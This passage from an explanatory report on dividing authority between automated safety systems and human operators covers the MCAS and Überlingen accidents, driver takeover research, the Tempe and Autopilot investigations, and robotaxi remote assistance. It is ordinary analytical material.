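Auto GCAS guards against human error and does not use machine learning. Its success supports the way it divides authority, but it does not show that a safeguard can detect pedestrians as well as Auto GCAS locates mountains. Auto GCAS can use a stored terrain map, while the van has to detect pedestrians as it drives.

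### MCAS

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. The main account of the causes is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigator.

The MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make it behave like earlier 737s. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too high in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

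The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On flight 610 that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down unnecessarily. The pilots could move the stabilizer back with an electric trim switch, but this also reset MCAS, which could activate again five seconds later. If they corrected only part of the movement, the next activation added to the remaining error. Boeing had originally limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement but later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. Since the stabilizer could move at most 4.2 degrees in that direction, two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the end of its range.

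Pulling back on the control column normally stops the electric trim from pushing the nose down, but Boeing disabled this function while MCAS was operating. The captain pulled back within two seconds of the first activation, yet the stabilizer kept moving for ten seconds. The pilots could have stopped it with two cutout switches, but their manuals did not mention MCAS, and the message meant to warn them that the sensors disagreed did not work on this aircraft.

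A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and went through 12 activations, before using the cutout switches, and they landed safely. On flight 610, the captain kept control by trimming repeatedly, then handed over to the first officer without explaining this. The first officer trimmed too little. The force on the column reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that regulations allow, and he could not hold altitude.

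Boeing had assumed, in line with official guidance, that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. Its simulator tests covered the 0.6-degree limit but not the 2.5-degree one, and left out the other false alarms that a bad sensor would cause. Boeing's pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one. KNKT also criticised the aircraft's maintenance and the two pilots' cooperation, so MCAS was not the only cause.

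Boeing later changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabilizer further than pilots can counter with the column.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that coordinates with its counterpart in the other aircraft and instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. The times below come from the official German report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

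| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS issues "climb" to the Tupolev and "descend" to the Boeing, and both aircraft descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS issues "increase descent" to the Boeing |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not notice |
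| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" to the Tupolev |

A copilot who had no duties on the Tupolev's flight twice pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled a visual alert that would have shown him the conflict two and a half minutes before the collision. He did not know about the TCAS instructions because the system did not send them to the ground.

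The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The TCAS instructions would also have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. TCAS can reverse its instructions, but only if the aircraft have swapped places vertically by more than 100 feet. These two descended almost together, so TCAS did not reverse its instructions.

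The rules were unclear about whether to follow TCAS or the controller. The Tupolev's operations manual called the controller's instructions and the crew's lookout the most important means of avoiding a collision, but it also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS. International documents allowed pilots to use their own judgement. Albright (2012) points out in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that US rules gave TCAS priority. He also describes a near miss 17 months earlier, in almost the same circumstances, between two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people.

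In October 2002, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would be too dangerous. It accepted that the pilot should in principle have the final say, but argued that a pilot has no better basis for the decision than TCAS. The argument is convincing when two aircraft are closing at over 700 knots in the dark.

Even when a rule is agreed, operators need training and practice to follow it. According to a summary of the Swiss investigation posted on a pilots' forum (Squawk7777, 2013), two aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern in June 2011, after one crew first followed TCAS and then the controller.

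### Five design rules

The three cases suggest five rules for dividing authority:

| Rule | Auto GCAS | MCAS in 2018 | TCAS at Überlingen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensing | GPS, inertial navigation and checks for faults | One sensor | Independent of the controller's radar |
| Limited authority | One manoeuvre, which ends when the aircraft is clear | A limit on each activation but not on the total | Instructions only |
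| Visible activation | Symbols on the display and a sound | No indication of its own | Visible to the crews but not to the controller |
| One agreed priority | The system acts last, and the pilot may interrupt | Pilots did not know that it existed | Contradictory rules |
| Override that works under stress | The pilot can interrupt at once | Pulling the column did not stop it | The crew could ignore it, and did |

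MCAS broke all five rules, so its failure does not show which one matters most. The Überlingen collision is more informative because TCAS had independent sensors, limited authority and an easy override, but these did not help because the people involved had no agreed priority. The rules come from the same cases that the table tests them on, so the good fit is not independent proof. Those cases also involve professional pilots, who have far more training than most drivers.

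A system with independent sensors needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. MCAS can safely stay off when its sensors disagree, because pilots can fly without it. If the van's automatic brake stayed off whenever the lidar and the detector disagreed, it would not brake for the pedestrians the detector had missed. The van should therefore brake for an unexplained obstacle in its lane, and the driver needs a way to cancel the braking.

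Limits on an automated system's authority have to cover repeated activations. An automatic brake limited to one second per activation can still stop a van on a motorway if it keeps activating.

The override should be an action people take instinctively, such as pulling the column or pressing a pedal. The team should test it on ordinary operators who do not expect the fault, with all the alarms the fault would trigger, because test pilots who know what is coming will find the right switch much sooner.

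### The case against an override

An override also lets a mistaken or careless person defeat the protection. The Tupolev crew acted against a correct instruction, F-16 pilots switched off their warnings, and Uber disabled the Volvo's automatic braking before the crash in Tempe. A designer might conclude that a well-tested safeguard should have no override.

Without a manual override, nobody can recover from a fault in the safeguard. The crew who flew the Lion Air jet the evening before it crashed stopped MCAS, an automated safeguard, only because they could cut off its control of the stabilizer.

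A simple calculation shows when an override reduces the number of crashes. Let f be the share of activations that are faulty, c the share of faulty activations that people cancel, and w the share of correct activations that they wrongly cancel. If every uncancelled faulty activation and every wrongly cancelled correct one causes an equally serious crash, the override helps when

fc > (1 − f)w.

Suppose 1 per cent of activations are faulty and people cancel 80 per cent of those. The override then helps only if they wrongly cancel fewer than about 0.8 per cent of correct activations. If only 0.1 per cent of activations are faulty, the limit falls to about 0.08 per cent. The objection therefore becomes stronger as the safeguard becomes more reliable.

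A team that removes the override relies entirely on its estimate of f, but it seldom knows f because serious faults are rare and may have causes that nobody tested. Boeing's analysis underestimated the danger from a faulty sensor, although the 737 fleet had recorded 25 false or genuine stall warnings around take-off in 17 years, most of them caused by faulty sensors.

It is usually better to keep the override and reduce its misuse. Auto GCAS does this partly by acting so late that an alert pilot rarely has a reason to cancel a correct manoeuvre. The van could let the driver cancel emergency braking by pressing the accelerator to the floor. This should cancel only the current activation, with protection returning automatically. The van should also record each use so its makers can find out whether the driver or the safeguard was wrong.

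## Keeping a supervisor able to take over

An override only helps if someone is ready to use it. The F-16's safeguard works even when the pilot is unconscious, but many automated cars rely on a driver who may have done nothing for half an hour and then has to steer around an obstacle within seconds. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people do this kind of job, and most of the results are discouraging.

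### The ironies of automation

The classic account of the problem is by Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper mostly about industrial plants. Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable. They automate the parts they understand and leave the operator with the rest, including the faults that nobody foresaw. Automation also takes away most of what the operator would need to deal with those faults:

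- Manual skill. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments. Someone out of practice overshoots and then has to correct, and cannot easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own mistakes.
- Knowledge of the process. People remember what they use. Many supervisors in 1983 had once run their plants by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have that experience.
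- A picture of the current situation. Plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to act immediately has no time for this.

A fault that requires an operator to take over usually also requires unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than normal when they are least prepared.

Monitoring the system is also hard. If software decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person can't check each decision and can only judge whether the overall behaviour seems acceptable. A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If the van's steering software corrects for a slowly deflating tyre, the driver may notice nothing until the software can no longer keep the van in its lane. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

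Better automation can make the combination of person and machine more dangerous. Suppose the van needs its driver's help once every 100 hours, and the driver fails to respond 1 per cent of the time, which leads to one unhandled failure every 10,000 hours. An improved van needs help only once every 1,000 hours, but its driver has stopped expecting trouble and fails to respond 20 per cent of the time. It has an unhandled failure every 5,000 hours, twice the original rate. If its driver failed to respond only 5 per cent of the time, the rate would be half the original. A team therefore cannot work out the benefit of automation from the software's reliability alone, though Bainbridge's argument does not prove that automation makes a system less safe.

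### Vigilance and complacency

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals towards the end of a long watch. He asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second, and the rate stayed near that level for the rest of the two-hour session.

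Bainbridge cites Mackworth's work to support her claim that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. The claim is too strong, since Mackworth's participants still caught almost three-quarters of the jumps they were watching for. But they had a jump to report every few minutes, while the driver of a good automated car may wait months for a failure.

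Vigilance declines even when people are trying to concentrate. Automation complacency is a separate tendency to check a system less when it usually works and there is something else to do. In an experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993, participants in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while software dealt with engine faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. They noticed only about a third of the misses when the software's reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it alternated between good and poor. They had little difficulty when watching the engines was their only task.

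*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Up to a point, it is a sensible way to divide attention, because checking a system that is nearly always right seems like wasted effort. A team that wants its supervisor to keep checking the system should therefore not give that person other tasks at the same time.

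In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers supervising a car that steered itself responded to hazards later and came closer to a collision than drivers who steered manually. Most of the manual drivers acted before the hazard became urgent.

### The steps of a takeover

A supervisor may have to notice a problem without help, as in a Level 2 car, or may receive a takeover request, as in a Level 3 car. Suppose a Level 3 version of the van is travelling at 20 m/s when it detects a construction site ahead and asks its driver to take control. The driver has to:

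1. Notice the request. Someone reading a phone can easily miss a light on the dashboard, but a sound or a vibrating seat is harder to ignore.
2. Look at the road and the mirrors.
3. Understand the situation, such as which lane is closed and whether a lorry is close behind.
4. Decide whether to brake, steer or do both.
5. Act, which may first mean putting down a phone and moving both hands and a foot into position.
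6. Stabilise the van, so that it is at a suitable speed and steady in its lane.

These steps can overlap or happen in the wrong order. A startled driver may grab the wheel and swerve before looking in the mirror.

Takeover time is usually measured only until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button, so it leaves out the time the driver needs to steady the vehicle. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking control. At 20 m/s, the van would travel at least 700 metres in that time.

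### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest comparison of takeover times. It covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

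The next table shows how much conditions changed the average within the same experiment.

| Condition | Compared with | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Visual request only | Sound or vibration | 1.41 s |
| More time available | Less time available | 1.35 s |
| Holding a device | Not holding one | 1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | Alert, with no other task | 1.19 s |
| First takeover | Second takeover | 1.00 s |
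| No request | A request | 0.58 s |
| Other traffic | No traffic | 0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, such as reading | No other task | 0.29 s |

The figures for visual requests, closed eyes and traffic each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, even though some experiments compared people in their twenties with people of about 70.

Holding a phone adds far more to a driver's takeover time than looking at a fixed screen does. Zhang and colleagues point to research in which drivers needed longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and process the takeover request. They recommend banning handheld devices wherever a takeover could be urgent.

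Drivers who have more time take over more slowly because they use it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat, so a long takeover can be a careful one. In the study with the longest average takeover time, 19.8 seconds, the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Some studies that gave drivers little time recorded fast but dangerous responses, with violent braking or steering. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against making a short takeover time a design goal in itself. They prefer longer-range sensors that give drivers more time.

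### Why the average is the wrong design figure

If a van gives its driver only the average time to take over, many drivers will have too little. Takeover times are skewed, with most drivers fairly quick and a few very slow. Suppose they follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The van is travelling at 20 m/s when the driver takes over and brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs another 40 metres to stop.

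| Driver the van allows for | Takeover time | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.8 s | 97 m |
| Slowest in 100 | 8.0 s | 200 m |
| Slowest in 1,000 | 11.7 s | 274 m |

If the van issued its takeover request 97 metres before the construction site, about 40 per cent of drivers would be unable to stop in time. At 200 metres, 1 per cent would still be unable to stop. In a fleet that issued 10,000 requests a day at that distance, this would happen 100 times a day, so the fleet would need a fallback that worked without the driver.

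The published figures also understate the problem. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures differences between group averages, so a designer cannot use it to estimate how slow an individual driver may be. The averages leave out participants who never responded. Most studies took place in simulators, and many tested the same person several times, although people respond about a second faster the second time.

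A team also cannot estimate the worst cases by extrapolating from alert drivers, because a driver who has fallen asleep differs from an alert one in more than speed. Zhang and colleagues warn that their analysis cannot establish how much time is safe, because crashes may depend on extremes that experiments rarely capture.

### Drivers who looked but did not act

Many cars check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, but this does not show that the driver has understood the situation. The clearest evidence comes from *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), which reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Two of the experiments, with 76 drivers, ended with an obstacle that the car would not avoid.

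Each participant supervised a Volvo for 30 minutes as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h on a track in Sweden. The car seemed to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat could control it. The researchers had told participants that the system could miss objects in the lane and that they had to intervene when necessary. Participants who looked away too often or for too long received reminders.

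The obstacle was either a garbage bag or an inflatable car. Drivers could see it briefly from about 200 metres away before the car in front hid it again. That car then changed lanes suddenly, revealing the obstacle about 60 metres, or three seconds, ahead. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28 per cent, hit the obstacle while looking at it. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be between about 19 and 39 per cent.

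Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, required 30 of the drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, with a visual reminder after five seconds without contact and a sound after ten. They found that this requirement made no difference to how drivers responded. Those who crashed generally reacted, steered and braked later than the others, and some without the requirement never touched the wheel.

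The groups differed mainly in what they expected. Afterwards, almost all the drivers who crashed said that, despite the instructions, they had thought the car would act, and all of them reported high trust that it would handle the obstacle. The crash may have affected their answers. They also knew that they were on a test track with staff in the car, and might have been more careful on a public road. Even so, a monitor that tracked only eyes and hands in the last few seconds would have classified many of the drivers who crashed as ready to take over.

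Their earlier behaviour gave more warning. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis of the same drives in which 70 per cent of those who crashed had spent little time looking at the road ahead during the previous half-hour. Drivers who responded slowly to the reminders or stared fixedly at the centre of the road were also at higher risk.

### The takeover sequence in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires Level 3 cars to give the driver a minimum time to respond. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake without the driver's supervision. These systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. The original rules, in force since January 2021, allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023.

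In the normal case, a takeover works as follows:

1. The system detects that it will have to stop driving and issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must do so early enough to stop the car before that point if the driver does not respond.
2. It switches off any on-board display that the driver is using for something other than driving, and continues to drive.
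3. If the driver has not responded, it makes the request more intense after at most four seconds.
4. The driver takes control. If the driver does this by holding the wheel in response to the request, the system must also confirm that the driver is attentive before it switches off.
5. If the driver still has not responded, the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. This manoeuvre brings the car to a minimal risk condition, usually a standstill.

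At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s², the most the system should normally use in this manoeuvre, takes about another 160 metres. The system therefore has to issue its request more than half a kilometre before a planned exit.

The ten-second minimum has exceptions. After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, such as loss of power, the system may begin the manoeuvre immediately. If a collision is imminent, which the regulation defines as no longer avoidable by braking at less than 5 m/s², the system has to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver. The driver can also override the system at any time.

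Ten seconds is several times the average takeover time in the experiments, and it is adequate according to one earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite. It is still too short for a sleeping driver, so the regulation also requires the system to check that the driver is available. The requirement to switch off displays does not cover a phone in the driver's hand, which the car cannot switch off.

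United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to the regulation. A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was still a draft in March 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) records a related proposal under which Regulation 157 would no longer apply to lane keeping systems approved under the new rules, giving manufacturers another route to approval. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency still gives Regulation 157 as the basis for approving these systems on its page *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, last updated in May 2026.

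### The operator in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 alerted its operator too late for anyone to respond, so the design depended on the operator already watching the road.

The operator was alone, supervising a system that usually worked. According to the NTSB report, she looked down towards the centre console, where her phone was, for about a third of the trip. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

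The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about complacency. Uber could have used recordings from cameras inside the cars to check whether operators were following its rules, but it rarely looked at them. Removing the second person from the car made the poor supervision worse. After the crash, Uber installed a system that detected inattention as it happened and alerted the operator.

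In March 2019 prosecutors said they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. Her lawyers disputed that she had been watching the television show on her phone. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and received three years of supervised probation.

Punishing an inattentive operator may deter some others, but it does little to prevent lapses of attention, which also occur in motivated volunteers. Uber had better options before the crash, such as reviewing a sample of recordings each week or keeping two people in the car.

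### The Autopilot investigations

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so its driver has to watch the road constantly. For years, the car checked this mainly by sensing whether the driver was applying a small turning force to the wheel. In March 2018 a Tesla using Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. The NTSB found that he had probably been distracted by a game on his phone, and that the car had sensed no force on the wheel during the last six seconds. The agency concluded that this force was a poor measure of attention.

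NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, after Teslas using driver assistance had hit emergency vehicles parked at crash scenes. It eventually reviewed 956 reported crashes. It set aside about half, mostly because the information was insufficient, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. The other 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to respond.
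- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for example on a wet surface.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off automatic steering.

NHTSA found that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of these. The agency called Tesla an industry outlier because the company combined weak checks on the driver with a system that people could use in many situations it was not designed for.

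These figures are much better evidence that Autopilot's checks allowed drivers to stop paying attention than that Autopilot increased the crash rate. They do not establish whether it did, because they include no comparison with the same drivers steering manually and Tesla did not receive data from every crash.

The 111 unintended disengagements are a different problem, and may be partly due to how the car checks for hands on the wheel. Drivers have to apply enough force for the sensor to detect their hands, but not so much that they switch off the automated steering. One driver interviewed in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* found it hard to do this without accidentally disengaging Autopilot.

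In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US vehicles and updated their software. The update made the alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver and suspended automatic steering for people who repeatedly ignored warnings. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 but opened another into whether the recall was adequate. It cited its own preliminary tests and crashes in updated cars, and noted that some changes required the owner's consent and that drivers could reverse them.

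That inquiry was still open in late 2025. In October 2025 NHTSA also began investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, after reports of cars running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes.

### Countermeasures

Camera-based driver monitoring tracks the direction of a driver's head and eyes, so it can detect someone looking at a phone with one hand resting on the wheel, which a force sensor cannot. It cannot detect whether the driver expects the car to brake for the garbage bag ahead. The camera may be more useful for tracking attention over the whole trip, since most of the Swedish drivers who crashed were already spending too little time looking at the road long before the obstacle appeared. A team would need to know how many drivers who did not crash showed the same pattern before it could set an alarm threshold.

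Escalating warnings begin with a message and add a sound, a vibration or braking if the driver does not respond. They are good at getting drivers to look up. In the Swedish experiments, the reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 28 per cent of them still hit the obstacle.

People also learn how to satisfy a warning system. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about 12,000 miles and received 3,858 attention warnings. After the first week, escalated warnings fell by nearly two-thirds, while initial warnings became more frequent. The drivers seem to have learned how long they could wait before responding. In the same year, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partially automated driving systems and found 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable.

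UN Regulation 171, published on EUR-Lex, sets minimum safety requirements for Level 2 systems and prohibits them from reducing the driver's control over the car. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists draft amendments from March 2026 that would change how a car assesses whether the driver is looking at the road and what it does if the driver becomes unavailable.

Lockouts disable the automation for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings. They give drivers a reason to pay attention, but their timing matters. One driver interviewed about disengagements described being "kicked out" of the system after forgetting to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone. If the automation switches off immediately, it leaves the car to someone who has just shown that they are not paying attention. It is safer for the automation to keep driving until the driver has clearly taken over,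 or to stop the car if they don't, and only then to lock the driver out.

Shorter shifts suit professional operators better than private drivers, who are unlikely to follow a schedule. Mackworth found that detection did not decline when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. A company testing automated vehicles could have two operators in the car swap roles every 30 minutes. Breaks do not remove complacency, however, because a rested operator can still trust the system too much.

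Practice improves takeovers more than it improves monitoring. Drivers are about a second faster the second time they take over. Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or train regularly on a simulator. A simple simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but training quick, accurate reactions requires a realistic one. She noted that operators of the most successful automation may need the most training, because they get so little experience on the job.

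Staged failures can make people more cautious, but Bainbridge warned against adding them during normal work because operators would stop trusting the system. This is less of a concern in training. In a 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that people who had experienced wrong advice during training checked the software more thoroughly afterwards than people who had only heard that it could be wrong. Some of them still followed wrong advice later.

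When an operator would have only a few seconds to respond to a failure, Bainbridge advised making the response automatic, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the system. Designers can also reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the software intervenes only in an emergency or when the driver is distracted. The person then keeps practising and has a reason to watch the road, but gives up much of the convenience of automation.

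A team that still wants to rely on a supervisor should test people who do not expect a failure. Each participant should drive long enough to become used to the system, then face one failure without warning. The team should record how many people never respond, how long the others take to regain stable control and whether they avoid the hazard. By the rule of three, the team would need about 300 participants, all of them successful, to support a claim that fewer than 1 per cent of people would fail. Testing 30 people ten times each would not be equivalent, because they would expect another failure after the first.

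## Staffing and running remote assistance

A driverless taxi has nobody on board who can take over, so staff in a control room have to help when its software cannot resolve a situation. In remote assistance, they respond to a query from the software or suggest a path, while the software keeps control of the steering and brakes. In remote driving, the staff steer and brake the vehicle themselves.

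Many of the public details about this work date from early 2026, when US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies that run automated vehicles. His office summarised the replies in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Neither side was neutral, since the companies were defending their own practices and Markey's office announced plans for legislation when it published the findings.

### Who steers

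Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, lets remote assistants give only advice. Its vehicles act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). In a typical session described in Motional's letter, a taxi that meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup point stops, then sends the control room a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The software checks the road again before the taxi moves.

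Waymo's agents do not watch particular vehicles. In its letter, the company says that a vehicle may send a question even when it could confidently proceed, that an answer takes seconds, and that the vehicle usually resolves the question by itself in the meantime. The vehicle can also reject the answer.

Tesla permits remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. In its letter, Tesla justifies this as a way to move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or field staff.

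The boundary between advice and control is not always clear. Waymo says that its agents never drive, but its US-based Event Response Team can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), Philip Koopman, a computer engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, criticizes several of the company's statements and accuses it of using careful wording to avoid the issue. A safety assessment should focus more on what a person's input can make the vehicle do than on whether that input is called advice or control, because an agent who never applies the brakes can still cause a crash by releasing them.

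### Network delay and lost links

Network delay increases the distance a remotely driven car travels before it brakes. Suppose the video takes 150 milliseconds to reach the operator, the operator takes one second to react, and the command takes another 150 milliseconds to return. At 10 mph, the car travels about 5.8 metres before it starts braking, 1.3 metres of it because of the network. At the van's 20 m/s, it would travel 26 metres, 6 metres of it because of the network. A low speed limit is therefore the main protection. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

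Nobody has established an equivalent figure for remote assistance. The companies' average one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, and May Mobility, a shuttle operator, reported a worst case of 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives medians of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. Markey's office cites this gap as an argument against overseas staff, but the argument is weak for a stationary car, because a tenth of a second adds little to an answer that takes several seconds.

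A remote agent's answer can be out of date by the time it reaches the vehicle. If an agent looks at a parked bus and replies four seconds later, the bus driver may have switched on the warning lights in the meantime. Each answer should therefore include the timestamp of the image the agent used, and the vehicle should discard the answer if the scene has changed since then.

When the link drops, a vehicle that relies on remote staff only for advice can keep driving itself or stop. Aurora's trucks would pull off the freeway, and Motional's taxis carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre. Markey's office objects that this assumes the vehicle can reach a safe place without help. The objection is fair, so designers must make every fallback work without an answer from the control room.

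A remotely driven car also has to detect when it loses its connection to the driver. If a car travelling at 10 mph waits half a second without a signal before treating the link as lost, then brakes at 5 m/s², it travels a little over 4 metres between losing the signal and stopping. Tesla checks the connection before the car accepts commands, but doesn't explain in its letter what happens if the link fails halfway through a manoeuvre.

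### What the companies withheld

None of the seven companies told Markey how often their staff intervene. Aurora replied that the frequency "varies." Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential business information, and Tesla left the question out of its response, according to TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage*. Tesla also omitted the questions about delay, past incidents and internal policies.

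Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026. The drop is consistent with better software, but Motional did not disclose the number of requests, so the percentages do not show whether the total fell.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks companies don't publish their remote assistance numbers because the numbers would show "how not-capable these systems really are", according to Futurism. The newsletter Changing Lanes replies that remote assistance is neither new nor particularly interesting. Cummings is guessing at a motive, and Waymo's cars also request help when they could proceed alone, so a raw request rate would be a poor measure of capability. That is a reason for companies to publish more detail, such as the share of answers that changed what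 the vehicle did.

Waymo's published figures give only a loose upper limit on how often its vehicles request help. It had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February 2026, and its fleet drove over four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles per agent-hour. If every agent were constantly busy and each request took a minute, there would be one request about every six miles, but the true rate could be a hundred times lower.

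### The Austin school bus

Markey also asked whether remote assistance had contributed to any crashes or near misses. Motional reported none. Aurora and May Mobility pointed out that their staff do not drive the vehicles, but a case in Austin, Texas, shows that advice alone can lead a vehicle to make a mistake. The account below comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

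At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a car behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

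Markey's office wondered whether the agent lacked a US driver's licence or saw outdated images. Neither seems likely, because Waymo's exemption from holding a US licence applies to agents abroad, and this agent was in Michigan, where the typical delay is short. *School Bus Fleet* magazine ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), but the NTSB had not determined a cause.

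A different fault had led to Waymo's recall a month earlier. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to students who were getting off (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to an August 2025 update that changed how its software predicted what others would do. The software includes a feature that keeps cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and moved off. Waymo counted 12 related citations and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November.

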